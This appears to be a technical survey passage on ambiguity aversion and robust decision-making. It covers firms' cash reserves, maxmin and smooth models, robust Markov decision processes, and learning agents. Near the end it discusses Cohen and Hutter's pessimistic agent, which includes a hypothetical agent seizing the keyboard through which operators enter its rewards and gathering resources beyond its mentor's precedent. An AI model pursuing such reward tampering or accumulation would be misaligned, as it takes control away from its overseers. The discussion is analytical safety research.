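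A firm may also keep cash to survive a bad year, and then doubt can instead make investors want a bigger reserve. Suppose that in a year of low revenue, a dollar of cash saves $2 by sparing the firm a forced sale of equipment. Investors who put the chance of such a year at 5% value the dollar at almost exactly $1, while those who fear a 20% chance value it at $1.16.

| What investors doubt | Dollar kept in the firm, if they trust their figures | Dollar kept in the firm, under their worst-case model |
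|---|---|---|
| Whether the project will succeed (50%, or as low as 30%) | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Whether revenue will fall short (5%, or as high as 20%) | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Whether revenue will fall short, and whether the equipment is worth saving (2 dollars, or as little as 1.10) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last row combines the two kinds of doubt. A shortfall seems more likely, but the business that the cash would rescue also seems less valuable, and the second effect is larger. A reserve held against losses therefore also depends on future opportunities, because those are often what would be lost.

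### Models in which the firm can run out

More elaborate models don't settle whether doubt raises or lowers reserves. Agliardi, Agliardi and Spanjers, in *Cash holdings and financing decisions under ambiguity*, study a firm that can't raise outside money and defaults when its cash runs out. The firm times its dividends to maximise their discounted value. They represent doubt with a number $c$, the weight the decision-maker gives to each of two equally likely movements, up and down. With no doubt, $c$ is one half. When $c$ is lower, the two weights add up to less than one and the missing weight goes to the worse outcome, which lowers both the expected growth of the firm's revenue and its perceived volatility. At $c = 0.3$, expected growth falls by 0.4 times the no-doubt volatility, and perceived volatility falls by about 8%.

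They find that the firm keeps its cash longer if this distortion is large enough, while a small distortion makes cash less attractive and dividends more so. The distortion has competing effects. Lower growth raises the risk of running out of cash but also makes the firm less valuable to protect, and lower volatility reduces the need for a cash reserve.

*Extrapolation Bias and Robust Dynamic Liquidity Management* reaches a more definite result. When shareholders are ambiguity-averse and long-term cash flows become more uncertain, the firm starts paying out at a lower level of cash and lets its cash fall further before raising new money. Ambiguity therefore reduces the reserve, whereas in models with risk alone, more volatile cash flow raises both thresholds. This fits the last row of the table, because shareholders who doubt the firm's long-term cash flows also doubt whether it is worth rescuing.

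### What firms do

The two best-known empirical results appear to contradict each other. *The Impact of Ambiguity on Managerial Investment and Cash Holdings* (Neamtiu, Shroff and colleagues, 2014) finds that firms invest less and hold more cash when macroeconomic ambiguity is high. Breuer and colleagues find that a firm's cash is worth less, and its managers hold less of it, when its investors are more averse to ambiguity.

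Neamtiu and colleagues use two measures of ambiguity. One is the variance premium, the gap between the stock-market variance implied by option prices and the variance that investors should expect. The other is the spread between professional forecasts of corporate profits. Their results hold after controlling for risk, investor sentiment and the state of the economy. They also find that ambiguity lowers the value of investment opportunities while risk raises it, so the measures are less likely to be capturing only risk. Still, neither measure isolates ambiguity. Investors pay a variance premium because they dislike uncertainty as well as because they perceive it, and forecasters can disagree even when each is confident.

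Ambiguity and aversion to it are different things, and the results might be reconciled if one concerns ambiguity and the other concerns aversion. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, a survey of a representative sample of investors, measured the two separately for a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign share index, and a cryptocurrency. People averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about all of them. The amount of ambiguity they perceived varied by asset, and was lower among people with more education and financial literacy.

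But the distinction can't explain opposite signs by itself. An investor who thinks the project's success rate is between 30% and 70%, and judges it by the worst case, uses 30%. Another who thinks the rate is between 10% and 90%, but moves only halfway from the midpoint to the worst case, also uses 30%. A wider range and stronger aversion both lower the figure. So if the same person decides and the doubt is about the same thing, more ambiguity and more aversion to it should move cash in the same direction.

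It seems more promising to look at what each study takes cash to be for and whose doubts it considers. Neamtiu and colleagues argue that a manager who fears a project will do badly rejects it and holds a riskless asset instead. For Breuer and colleagues, investors value cash less because they fear what it will eventually finance.

The two accounts also agree that doubt makes projects less attractive. Dicks and Kim (2021) find the same in US data from 1971 to 2020. They infer investors' uncertainty aversion from how much a firm's shares rise in the three days around an earnings announcement. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure, about 8%, goes with 6.2% less total investment by the median firm in the next quarter.

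It is still unclear where the uninvested money goes. If a firm cuts its investment by 10 and borrows no less, it must either hold 10 more in cash or pay out 10 more. During a temporary spell of macroeconomic ambiguity, it makes sense to hold the cash, because the projects may look good again next year. A firm whose investors are always wary has less reason to wait. This difference would explain both results, but nobody has shown that it does. Zhao, Liu and Pan (2023), in *Cash Holding, Ambiguity Aversion, And Investment Puzzles*, also study cash and investment together, which is probably the right approach.

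### Cash for ambiguity, derivatives for risk

Friberg and Seiler (2017), in *Risk and ambiguity in 10-Ks*, come closer to measuring what a particular firm doubts. They built separate measures of risk and ambiguity from the text of US firms' annual reports for 1995–2013. Ambiguity was high in high-technology industries, for example, and risk was high for firms selling homogeneous goods. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. A firm held more cash when its ambiguity rose, and was more likely to use derivatives (contracts whose payoff depends on something like a price or an exchange rate) when its risk rose.

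This would be expected if firms hedge the dangers they can specify and hold reserves against the rest. A copper mine can protect itself against a fall in prices by selling its output in advance at a fixed price. But a software company that fears a rival product can't buy a contract that pays out if the product appears, because it can't say what the product will be. The finding is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Breuer and colleagues, since high-technology firms should depend heavily on doubtful future projects. However, it is based on changes in how much ambiguity a firm describes, not on how averse its investors are to ambiguity.

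One weakness of text measures is that lawyers write much of an annual report. A firm may describe more unknowns because a new rule requires it to. Comparing one firm's reports over time doesn't remove this problem.

Hommel and Piquard (2025), in *The Financial Engineering of Resilience*, used data on individual derivative contracts to show that European firms with plenty of cash hedge their currency risks no less than other firms do. If cash and derivatives were substitutes, the cash-rich firms would hedge less. The firms in the study face large currency risks and hedge a substantial part of them, but not all. Hommel and Piquard call this a puzzle for theories in which firms leave risks unhedged because they have liquid reserves. The finding is less puzzling if firms hold cash for dangers that no currency contract covers, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

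### Reserves that somebody may take

Two other studies examine uncertainty about government policy, both with international samples, and their results conflict. Policy uncertainty isn't the same as ambiguity, since a firm can face a wide range of outcomes from a new tax and still know the odds. Khong, Foong and Hooy (2025), in *Domestic Economic Policy Uncertainty, US Macroeconomic Uncertainty and Corporate Cash Holdings*, find that firms in 18 countries held more cash between 2003 and 2023 when either domestic policy or the US economy was more uncertain.

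*Economic Policy Uncertainty, Institutional Environments, and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2022) finds the reverse in another large international sample, where firms hold less cash when policy is uncertain. It attributes this to investors worrying more that managers will take money for themselves and that politicians will extract it, since cash is the easiest asset to take. The market also values excess cash at a discount when policy is uncertain, though the discount is smaller where investors are better protected.

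Here the reserve is in doubt because the danger can grow with it, a possibility that the saver's return didn't include. In a well-known case from the 1990s, Chrysler's large cash holdings attracted Kirk Kerkorian, a shareholder who campaigned against the company and could threaten its managers.

If a larger reserve is more likely to be seized, there is a limit to useful accumulation, even for an agent that would like as large a reserve as possible. Suppose a reserve of $x$ has a chance of $x/100$ of being seized entirely. The agent expects to keep $x(1 - x/100)$, which is largest at $x = 50$, where it equals 25. If the agent fears that the chance could be as high as $x/50$, the amount it expects to keep in the worst case is largest at $x = 25$. Doubling the feared chance of seizure therefore halves the reserve that is best for the agent, and adding to the reserve beyond that point lowers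 its worst-case expectation.

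## How many models to fear, and whether the fear lasts

In the last example, the agent halved its reserve when the feared chance of seizure doubled. Most effects of doubt depend on how far the feared models are from the agent's best guess. An investor sells some of her shares if she fears slightly lower returns, and all of them if she fears much lower returns. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow the set of feared models to be any size, so something else has to limit it.

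### Models that are hard to tell apart

Hansen and Sargent argue that an agent should fear only models that it could easily mistake for its baseline. Suppose a statistician has $T$ observations and knows that they came from either the baseline or the worst-case model. She picks the model that makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of her chances of picking the wrong model when the baseline is true and when the worst-case model is true. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different.

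In the simplest case, the worst-case model lowers the mean of a normally distributed shock by $d$ standard deviations in every period. The statistician picks whichever mean is closer to the sample average, so she errs with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac12\, d\sqrt{T}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d = 0.27$, the shift that the fearful saver planned for, this is 0.20 with 40 observations and 0.04 with 160.

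QuantEcon calculates the probability for the saver whose lower patience offsets his fear. In his worst-case model at $\sigma = -0.066$, the effect of a shock on the gap between his consumption and satiation grows by 3.1% a period, while under the baseline it stays constant.

| Observations | Detection error probability | Effect of an initial shock by then, worst-case model (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
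| 20 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 160 | 0.02 | 130 |

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini suggested that a fear is plausible if this probability is above 0.2. By that standard, the saver can reasonably hold this fear with ten years of quarterly data but not with forty. With ten years, the probability is still 0.203 just before the breakdown point, so the threshold excludes almost no fear that the model can represent. The probability is also a more practical measure than $\theta$, whose value depends on the units of consumption.

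The threshold itself is only a convention. Take the investor with $\gamma = 3$ who estimates an excess return of 6% from 100 years of data with a volatility of 20%. If she plans for the lowest return that passes the test, her portfolio depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Excess return she plans for | Share of wealth in the risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no doubt) | 6.0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3.9% | 33% |
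| 0.2 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 7% |

At 0.2, she plans for a return 1.68 standard errors below her estimate, almost exactly the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, so the convention is about as arbitrary as the usual ones in statistics.

A deeper limitation is that the test uses only past data. If a model matches the baseline until today and departs from it tomorrow, its detection error probability is 0.5, however disastrous the departure. The test can therefore limit fears about stable features of the world, but not fears of a future change.

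### Improbable models

Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, disputes advocates' claim that robust control needs fewer prior assumptions than Bayesian methods. In his example, a central bank knows only a range for the persistence of inflation and a range for the effect of output on inflation. The worst model always combines either the highest persistence with the weakest effect or the lowest persistence with the strongest effect. The bank's policy therefore depends on where it sets the limits of the two ranges, and the models at those limits may be very improbable.

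How improbable the worst-case models are depends on how the agent builds the set. A Bayesian who started without strong opinions would give a probability of about 5% to an excess return at or below the 2.6% in the table. Suppose instead that a bank has ten parameters, estimated with independent errors, and fears that all ten are wrong by 1.68 standard errors in the harmful direction. If errors of that size are equally harmful and their harms add up, the chance of a total harm at least that large is about 1 in 20 million. A limit on relative entropy largely avoids this problem because it restricts the combined error, so a model that distorts all ten parameters must distort each one less. Svensson's objection is therefore strongest against sets that give many parameters separate ranges.

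Barlevy adds that a robust policy usually also does well in situations close to the worst case, so it isn't tailored to a single scenario.

### Between the average and the worst case

An agent that can assign rough probabilities to its models can choose a middle course between averaging over them and considering only the worst. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the smooth model that the section on saving used. The curvature of the function $\phi$ sets how much extra weight the agent gives to bad models.

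Suppose an urn of 100 balls has either 30 or 70 red ones, and a bet on red pays 100. With $\phi(x) = -e^{-ax}$, the bet is worth:

| Aversion to ambiguity, $a$ | Both urns equally likely | 1% chance of the urn with 30 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 50 | 69.6 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 69.5 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 68.8 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 52.9 |
| Unlimited (maxmin) | 30 | 30 |

The last column answers Svensson's objection. An improbable bad model barely affects the value unless aversion is high, whereas under maxmin it determines the value completely. But this answer works only for agents that can assign probabilities to their models, which Barlevy's policymakers can't do.

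### Fearing the wrong things

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims worries instead that economists choose the feared models for mathematical convenience. The robust-control studies of monetary policy that he reviewed in 2001 varied the coefficients of a model that was valid only near its normal state. They assumed away two questions he considered much more important: whether inflation affects output in the long run, and whether the economy could fall into a deflationary spiral once interest rates neared zero. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in 2008, so at least one of the neglected dangers was real. Sims fears that talk of robustness will distract policymakers from such possibilities. A detection error probability can't identify the models that economists have left out, because it measures only how far a given alternative lies from the baseline.

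He still thinks worst-case calculations are useful, because a policymaker can work out which prior beliefs would justify the robust policy and ask whether they are reasonable. Barlevy points out that such beliefs don't always exist. For the lost hiker, no probability distribution over the road's location makes the worst-case path the shortest on average.

The first section described Sims's objection about the sure-thing principle and Dutch books. Barlevy replies that expected-utility agents are also open to some kinds of Dutch book, as Yaari showed in 1998, so preferring one vulnerability to the other is a matter of taste.

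### Plans that change with the news

Violating the sure-thing principle causes more trouble when the agent receives information between decisions. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the other 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10.

| Bet | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 |
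| Black or yellow | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 |

Suppose a maxmin agent already holds a ticket on yellow and can add a ticket on black or on red. He will learn whether the ball is yellow before he chooses. He plans to add red, because tickets on red and yellow together have the highest value. If he then learns that the ball isn't yellow, he applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in his set. Black now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and red has one between 0 and 2/3, so he picks black. He ends up with tickets on black and yellow, which he had valued at half as much as tickets on red and yellow.

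If he doesn't foresee the switch, he may pay a small fee to follow the plan and finish with less in every state than he could have had without the fee. If he foresees it, he may refuse free information so he can stick to red.

He could also keep to his plan by discarding the distributions that would make him switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that he then has to take sunk costs into account. If the ticket on yellow costs 3, he buys it, and he picks red when he learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it costs 4, he doesn't buy it, and he picks black after the same news. The price changes his later choice even though it gives him no information about the ball.

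Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts these examples but not the conclusion that ambiguity aversion is irrational. He argues that an agent can't combine unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, two attractive properties. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plans it made earlier, and consequentialism means judging each decision only by what can still happen. An agent that gives up dynamic consistency may refuse information because it values commitment.

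In his modified example, the agent without information must choose between betting on black or yellow, worth 3.33, and betting on red alone, worth 0. With information, the agent could bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise, a plan worth 6.67. The information is therefore worth 3.33 if he can commit to the plan. If he can't, he will pick black when the ball isn't yellow, and the information is worth nothing.

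Siniscalchi compares this agent to a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison, because a smoker can't reason away an addiction but an agent can revise a way of modelling the world that serves him badly. Siniscalchi replies that if the agent keeps his preferences after thinking them over, calling them embarrassing only expresses the critic's taste. Nehring goes further and argues that robust choice naturally depends on context, so it may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

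Both sides agree on what the agent does. The dispute hardly matters for someone making one decision, but a saver or central bank acts every period and needs a plan it will follow. The multiplier version avoids the problem in this urn, but its agent doesn't make Ellsberg's choices here, because with a baseline of one third for each colour it is indifferent between black and red both before and after the news.

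### Sets of models that keep plans consistent

Epstein and Schneider keep maxmin and consequentialism and instead restrict the set of models, an approach Siniscalchi describes as the most popular in applied work. Their condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to include every combination of a feared probability for the news with a feared model of what follows it.

In the urn, the news "not yellow" has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black has a probability in the same range once the agent hears it. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives a model in which black has a probability of only 1/9, and the enlarged set includes this model even though the agent knows that a third of the balls are black. Red or yellow is now worth 0 in the worst case, while black or yellow is still worth 3.33. The agent therefore plans from the start to pick black and later does so, but he is consistent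 only because he disregards what he knew about the share of black balls.

Rectangularity is easier to accept when the doubts concern each period separately. If Nature can lower the mean of a saver's shock by up to 0.27 standard deviations every period, regardless of what happened before, the set of models is already rectangular. A set defined by a single entropy budget for the whole horizon usually isn't, because what Nature can do later depends on how much of the budget it has already used.

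However, a limit that renews every period eventually conflicts with the data. A steady shift of 0.27 standard deviations just passes the 0.2 test with 40 observations but clearly fails it with 160. A saver who never revises his limit would still plan for a decline that his records make very unlikely.

Suppose he instead recalculates his plan each period, using the largest shift that still passes the test. The feared shift is then $1.68/\sqrt{T}$, which halves between 40 and 160 observations. Take the saver with exponential utility from the section on saving, with $\gamma = 1$ and a slightly impatient discount factor of 0.92. After 40 observations, he plans for consumption to grow by about 0.02 a period, so he accumulates. After 160, the growth has stopped, because his remaining fear only just offsets his impatience. (This ignores that he might anticipate his own learning.)

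### Doubts that data can remove

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, let the set of models shrink as evidence arrives. Their agent keeps every theory whose likelihood, given the data so far, is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that of the best-fitting theory. It updates these theories by Bayes' rule and applies maxmin to the result. A theory can specify both a fixed feature of the world and a part that may differ from period to period.

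Two urns of ten balls show why this distinction matters. In the fixed urn the balls never change. In the other urn, seven balls stay the same, but somebody replaces the remaining three before every draw by an unknown method. Suppose half of all draws are red and $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent then gives the next draw these probabilities of being red:

| Draws so far | Fixed urn | Urn with three balls replaced |
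|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

For the urn with replacements, the agent evaluates each possible number of permanent red balls using the replacements that best fit the draws. It eventually concludes that three or four of the permanent balls are red. But it can't learn anything about the next three replacements from past draws, so its range of probabilities never narrows to a single value.

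An investor who is unsure only about a fixed average return is like the agent with the fixed urn. Epstein and Schneider find that such an investor owns more shares over time as their confidence grows. An investor who thinks each year brings new circumstances keeps some doubt forever. Other doubts, such as whether shocks to US income last for decades or forever, would disappear in principle but take too long in practice.

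### When every model on the list is wrong

Learning of this kind assumes that one of the agent's theories is true. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, study an agent that has a set $Q$ of models it takes seriously but fears that none is exactly right. In the version with relative entropy, the agent values an act $f$ at

$$\min_{q \in Q} \left[-\theta \log E_q\, e^{-u(f)/\theta}\right].$$

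The bracket is the multiplier value with $q$ as the baseline, and the agent takes the lowest value across the set. This becomes maxmin over $Q$ as $\theta$ goes to infinity, and the ordinary multiplier version if $Q$ has only one member. For the original bet on red, with a share of red balls between 0.3 and 0.7, the maxmin value is 30. At $\theta = 200$ the value falls to 25, because the agent also allows for models outside that range.

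This formula doesn't determine how $\theta$ should change with experience. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes the agent's concern depend on how well its models have explained the data. The concern fades if one of them fits about as well as any model could, and grows if they all fit badly.

Suppose the agent considers shares of red between 0.3 and 0.7. If the true share is 0.6, one of its models fits and its concern can disappear. If the true share is 0.8, its best model is about 13 times less likely than the correct model after 100 draws, and about 150 billion times less likely after 1,000.

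The agent's long-run behaviour depends on how quickly it becomes dissatisfied with its models when they fail to explain the evidence. An agent that judges its models by their average misfit per observation ends up maximising expected utility if one of them is correct, and using robust control if none is. If all the models are wrong, a more demanding agent moves towards maxmin, while a very forgiving one still trusts them.

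Lanzani also finds that an agent's concern about its model can rise and fall in cycles, because the agent's own actions affect what it observes. For example, a central bank that makes only small policy moves may find that its model explains the results well. The bank then becomes more confident and makes larger moves, whose effects the model predicts badly, and its concern returns. A good fit can therefore be misleading, since an agent that stays cautious may never see the conditions in which its model fails.

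## Worst-case rules in formal theories of learning agents

A cautious central bank that never sees its model fail is learning from data that its own actions produce. Computer scientists study such problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. Some have designed reinforcement learning agents that plan for the worst case, and have proved theorems about what these agents do.

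### Robust Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible probabilities and picks the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the idea to 1973. The best-known results come from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

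Let $v(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, $\gamma$ its discount factor, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ the set of probabilities it fears after taking action $a$ there. The worst-case Bellman equation is

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

The agent can solve it by starting from any guess for $v$ and computing the right side over and over.

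Suppose a farmer with an empty barn can either eat this year's harvest, for a reward of 1, or store it. With a full barn he gets 1.1 a year, because he can wait for good prices. His discount factor is 0.9. In a year that starts with an empty barn, drought has up to a 10% chance of ruining him permanently. In a year that starts with a full barn, damp has up to a 50% chance of rotting the contents.

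| What the farmer fears | Guaranteed value of always eating the harvest | Guaranteed value of refilling the barn whenever it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9.9 |
| Drought | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Drought and damp, each at its worst | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| One fixed climate, somewhere between dry and damp | 5.3 | 6.8 |

The farmer fills the barn if he fears drought, but not if he also fears that damp will spoil the stored harvest. Similarly, investors who doubted a firm's projects wanted it to hold less cash. The last row shows that the answer also depends on how the two risks are related. A climate dry enough for drought would preserve the harvest, so the two risks can't both be at their worst. If the risk of damp falls steadily from 50% to zero as the risk of drought rises from zero to 10%, the farmer does better to fill the barn.

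### Letting nature choose separately at each state

The Bellman equation takes the minimum separately for each state and action, so it can't represent a single fixed climate. The farmer's worst case is then a dry climate whenever his barn is empty and a damp one whenever it is full. He gives up storage to guard against this combination, which can't occur. The assumption that the worst case can differ by state and action is a version of the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider use to keep plans consistent.

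Choosing the worst case separately for each situation can also make a useful hedge look worthless, as an example adapted from Grand-Clément shows. Each day, a street vendor is equally likely to work in the park or at the station. In the park he sells ice cream and earns 1 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. At the station he can either do nothing or sell umbrellas, which earns him 1 on a wet day and loses him 1 on a dry one. The chance of rain is the same in both places but could be anything. If he sells umbrellas on half of his station days, he earns an average of 1/4 a day whatever the chance of rain. But if the worst case is chosen separately for each place, it is rain in the park and sunshine at the station. Selling umbrellas then looks like a pure loss, so he never does it, and the most he can guarantee himself is an average of zero.

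Researchers accept this excess caution because it makes the problem solvable. Grand-Clément shows that without the assumption, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. With the assumption, there is always a best policy that assigns one action to each state, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

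Such a policy doesn't need memory, which is odd for a learning agent. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tossing a coin every time guarantees a total of 2.4, while trying one door and then sticking with whichever is right guarantees 4.3. Now suppose that one door leads to the reward with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can take any value. The worst case is $p = 1/2$, where there is nothing to learn, and the best guarantee is 2.4 again. Learning from experience can't improve that guarantee, though it would help the agent for nearly every other value of $p$.

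### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns by assigning a prior probability to each world-model in a list and updating these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$, then applies maxmin to the selected models. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, setting $\beta = 0.8$ keeps the first two and $\beta = 0.95$ keeps the first three. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic because it considers the worst case over more models.

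On its own, this agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their current probabilities. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world and defers to the mentor if that exceeds its own guaranteed value by more than a random margin. For example, if the agent can guarantee 0.4, the mentor would earn 0.7, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. It also defers whenever its guaranteed value is zero.

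Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually expects to earn at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main theorem is about events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ of a suitable kind, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E} .$$

Here $w_E$ is the prior probability of a trap model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the trap's probability never falls relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the trap is always among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause $E$ has a guaranteed value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action or asks the mentor. The agent's designers needn't be able to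 describe $E$ or even have thought of it.

The bound requires a lot of pessimism. If the trap model starts with a probability of one in a million, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999999 for the theorem to guarantee 99% safety. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. This helps, but it can't make the trap model more probable relative to the true model. If the trap model starts out a thousand times less probable than the true model, $\beta$ must still be about 0.99999.

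Cohen and Hutter also assume that the agent's list includes the true world-model, and that rewards in the true world never fall below some positive level. The list must also include the trap models, so Cohen and Hutter include every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory. As a result, the theorem covers only events that a program could recognise within similar limits. The list is also too large for anyone to run the agent in practice.

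### Gathering resources by familiar means

The theorem still allows the agent to gather resources as its mentor has done. Suppose the mentor has often bought supplies and has held as many as 1,000 units. Buying supplies then has a precedent, and experience has refuted the trap model that predicts disaster from it, so the agent may buy them too, even more often than the mentor did. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. However high $\beta$ is, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

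Holding more than 1,000 units, however, would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make the purchase that first takes it past that figure. Cohen and Hutter add that, with the same high probability, an unprecedented event has no value to the agent as a means to later reward, so a stock above 1,000 units is worthless by the agent's worst-case estimate. The mentor's history therefore sets a ceiling on accumulation, regardless of how large a loss the agent fears.

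The mentor can raise the ceiling by setting new precedents. In the coin example, an observer who watches long enough will become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. Reaching that confidence is an unprecedented event, and it is certain to happen at any $\beta$. For a very pessimistic agent, both theorems can hold only if the mentor usually makes the choice that convinces the observer. Similarly, an agent could build up a stock of 1,000 units and leave the mentor to make the next routine purchase, which would set a new precedent.

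Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that might seize the keyboard on which people type in its rewards. They note that keeping the keyboard could plausibly require controlling all existing infrastructure, which would be accumulation on the largest scale. An ordinary Bayesian agent that isn't sure whether its reward is the typed number or the operators' satisfaction could gain from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from doing so, because the operators would be displeased. Planning against a hostile nature may make control worthwhile, as an earlier section argued, but not if the agent distrusts the means of gaining it. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

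### Hedging by varying one's actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a widely used method that rewards an agent for varying its actions. The agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and $\log N$ if it chooses evenly among $N$ actions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that this agent also solves a worst-case problem.

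A single decision is enough to see why. Suppose an adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not which action will come up. It can cut the reward $r(a)$ of each action by an amount $\delta(a)$, provided that $\log \sum_a e^{\delta(a)} \le \varepsilon$. The most harmful cuts leave the agent with

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) + H(\pi) - \varepsilon ,$$

which is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant. If every route to a goal pays 5 and $\varepsilon = 3$, an agent that always takes the same route can guarantee only 2. Choosing evenly between two routes guarantees 2.7, and choosing among ten guarantees 4.3, because the adversary has to spread its cuts over all of them. This is Raiffa's coin with more sides, and it needs the same assumption that the adversary can't react to the draw.

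Over several steps, the agent also has a reason to keep its options open by going where many good actions are available, though each doubling of the number of equally good routes adds only 0.7 to the entropy. Like the equal-weights portfolio, this preference has the weakness that it depends on how the options are listed. Listing one road as two raises the entropy without making the agent any safer.

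The result for changes in the surroundings is weaker. To do well under altered transition probabilities, an agent must train on a pessimistic version of its reward, and the theorem then gives only a lower bound on its worst-case performance. The pessimistic version takes the logarithm of the reward and adds a bonus for states in which it is hard to predict what comes next. Eysenbach and Levine explain that such states should be harder for an adversary to exploit. The agent therefore seeks out unpredictable surroundings, unlike the farmer who accepted a fixed price for his crop.

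Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the idea with a simulated robot that learned to push a puck to a goal and then met a barrier that hadn't been there in training. The policy from standard learning used one route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round it. They stress that this robustness appears only when the weight on entropy is fairly large.

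### Learning rules that hold only in part

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs the true world on its list, a demanding requirement when the world is far more complicated than the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid this requirement. A hypothesis in their theory can leave parts of the world unspecified. A household robot, for example, might have exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

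Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that repeatedly picks an action $a$ and sees an outcome $o$. A hypothesis $M$ gives a set $M(a)$ of possible distributions for the outcome. Nature may choose a different one each time and may react to everything the agent has done. The most that the agent can guarantee per round if $M$ is true is

$$V_M = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[r(a,o)] ,$$

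where $r$ is the reward. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is $T\,V_M$ minus its expected total reward, in the worst environment that $M$ allows.

The agent aims to keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, $T$, for every hypothesis in its list. If the list is simple enough to learn, the agent's average reward then approaches or exceeds the guaranteed value of whichever hypothesis is true. For a robust Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, Appel and Kosoy bound the regret after $T$ episodes by roughly $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. Running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth. They don't offer an efficient algorithm that achieves the regret bound.

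Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent then does at least as well as the most favourable one guarantees. Suppose that, under one true hypothesis, lever A pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and lever B between 40% and 80%. Pulling lever B then guarantees a payout at least 40% of the time. If lever A also pays out at least 60% of the time, and the agent's list includes that hypothesis, the agent's average payout rate will approach 60% or more. The agent plans for the worst case within each hypothesis but learns which hypotheses hold, so it needn't waste experience as the agent with the two doors did.

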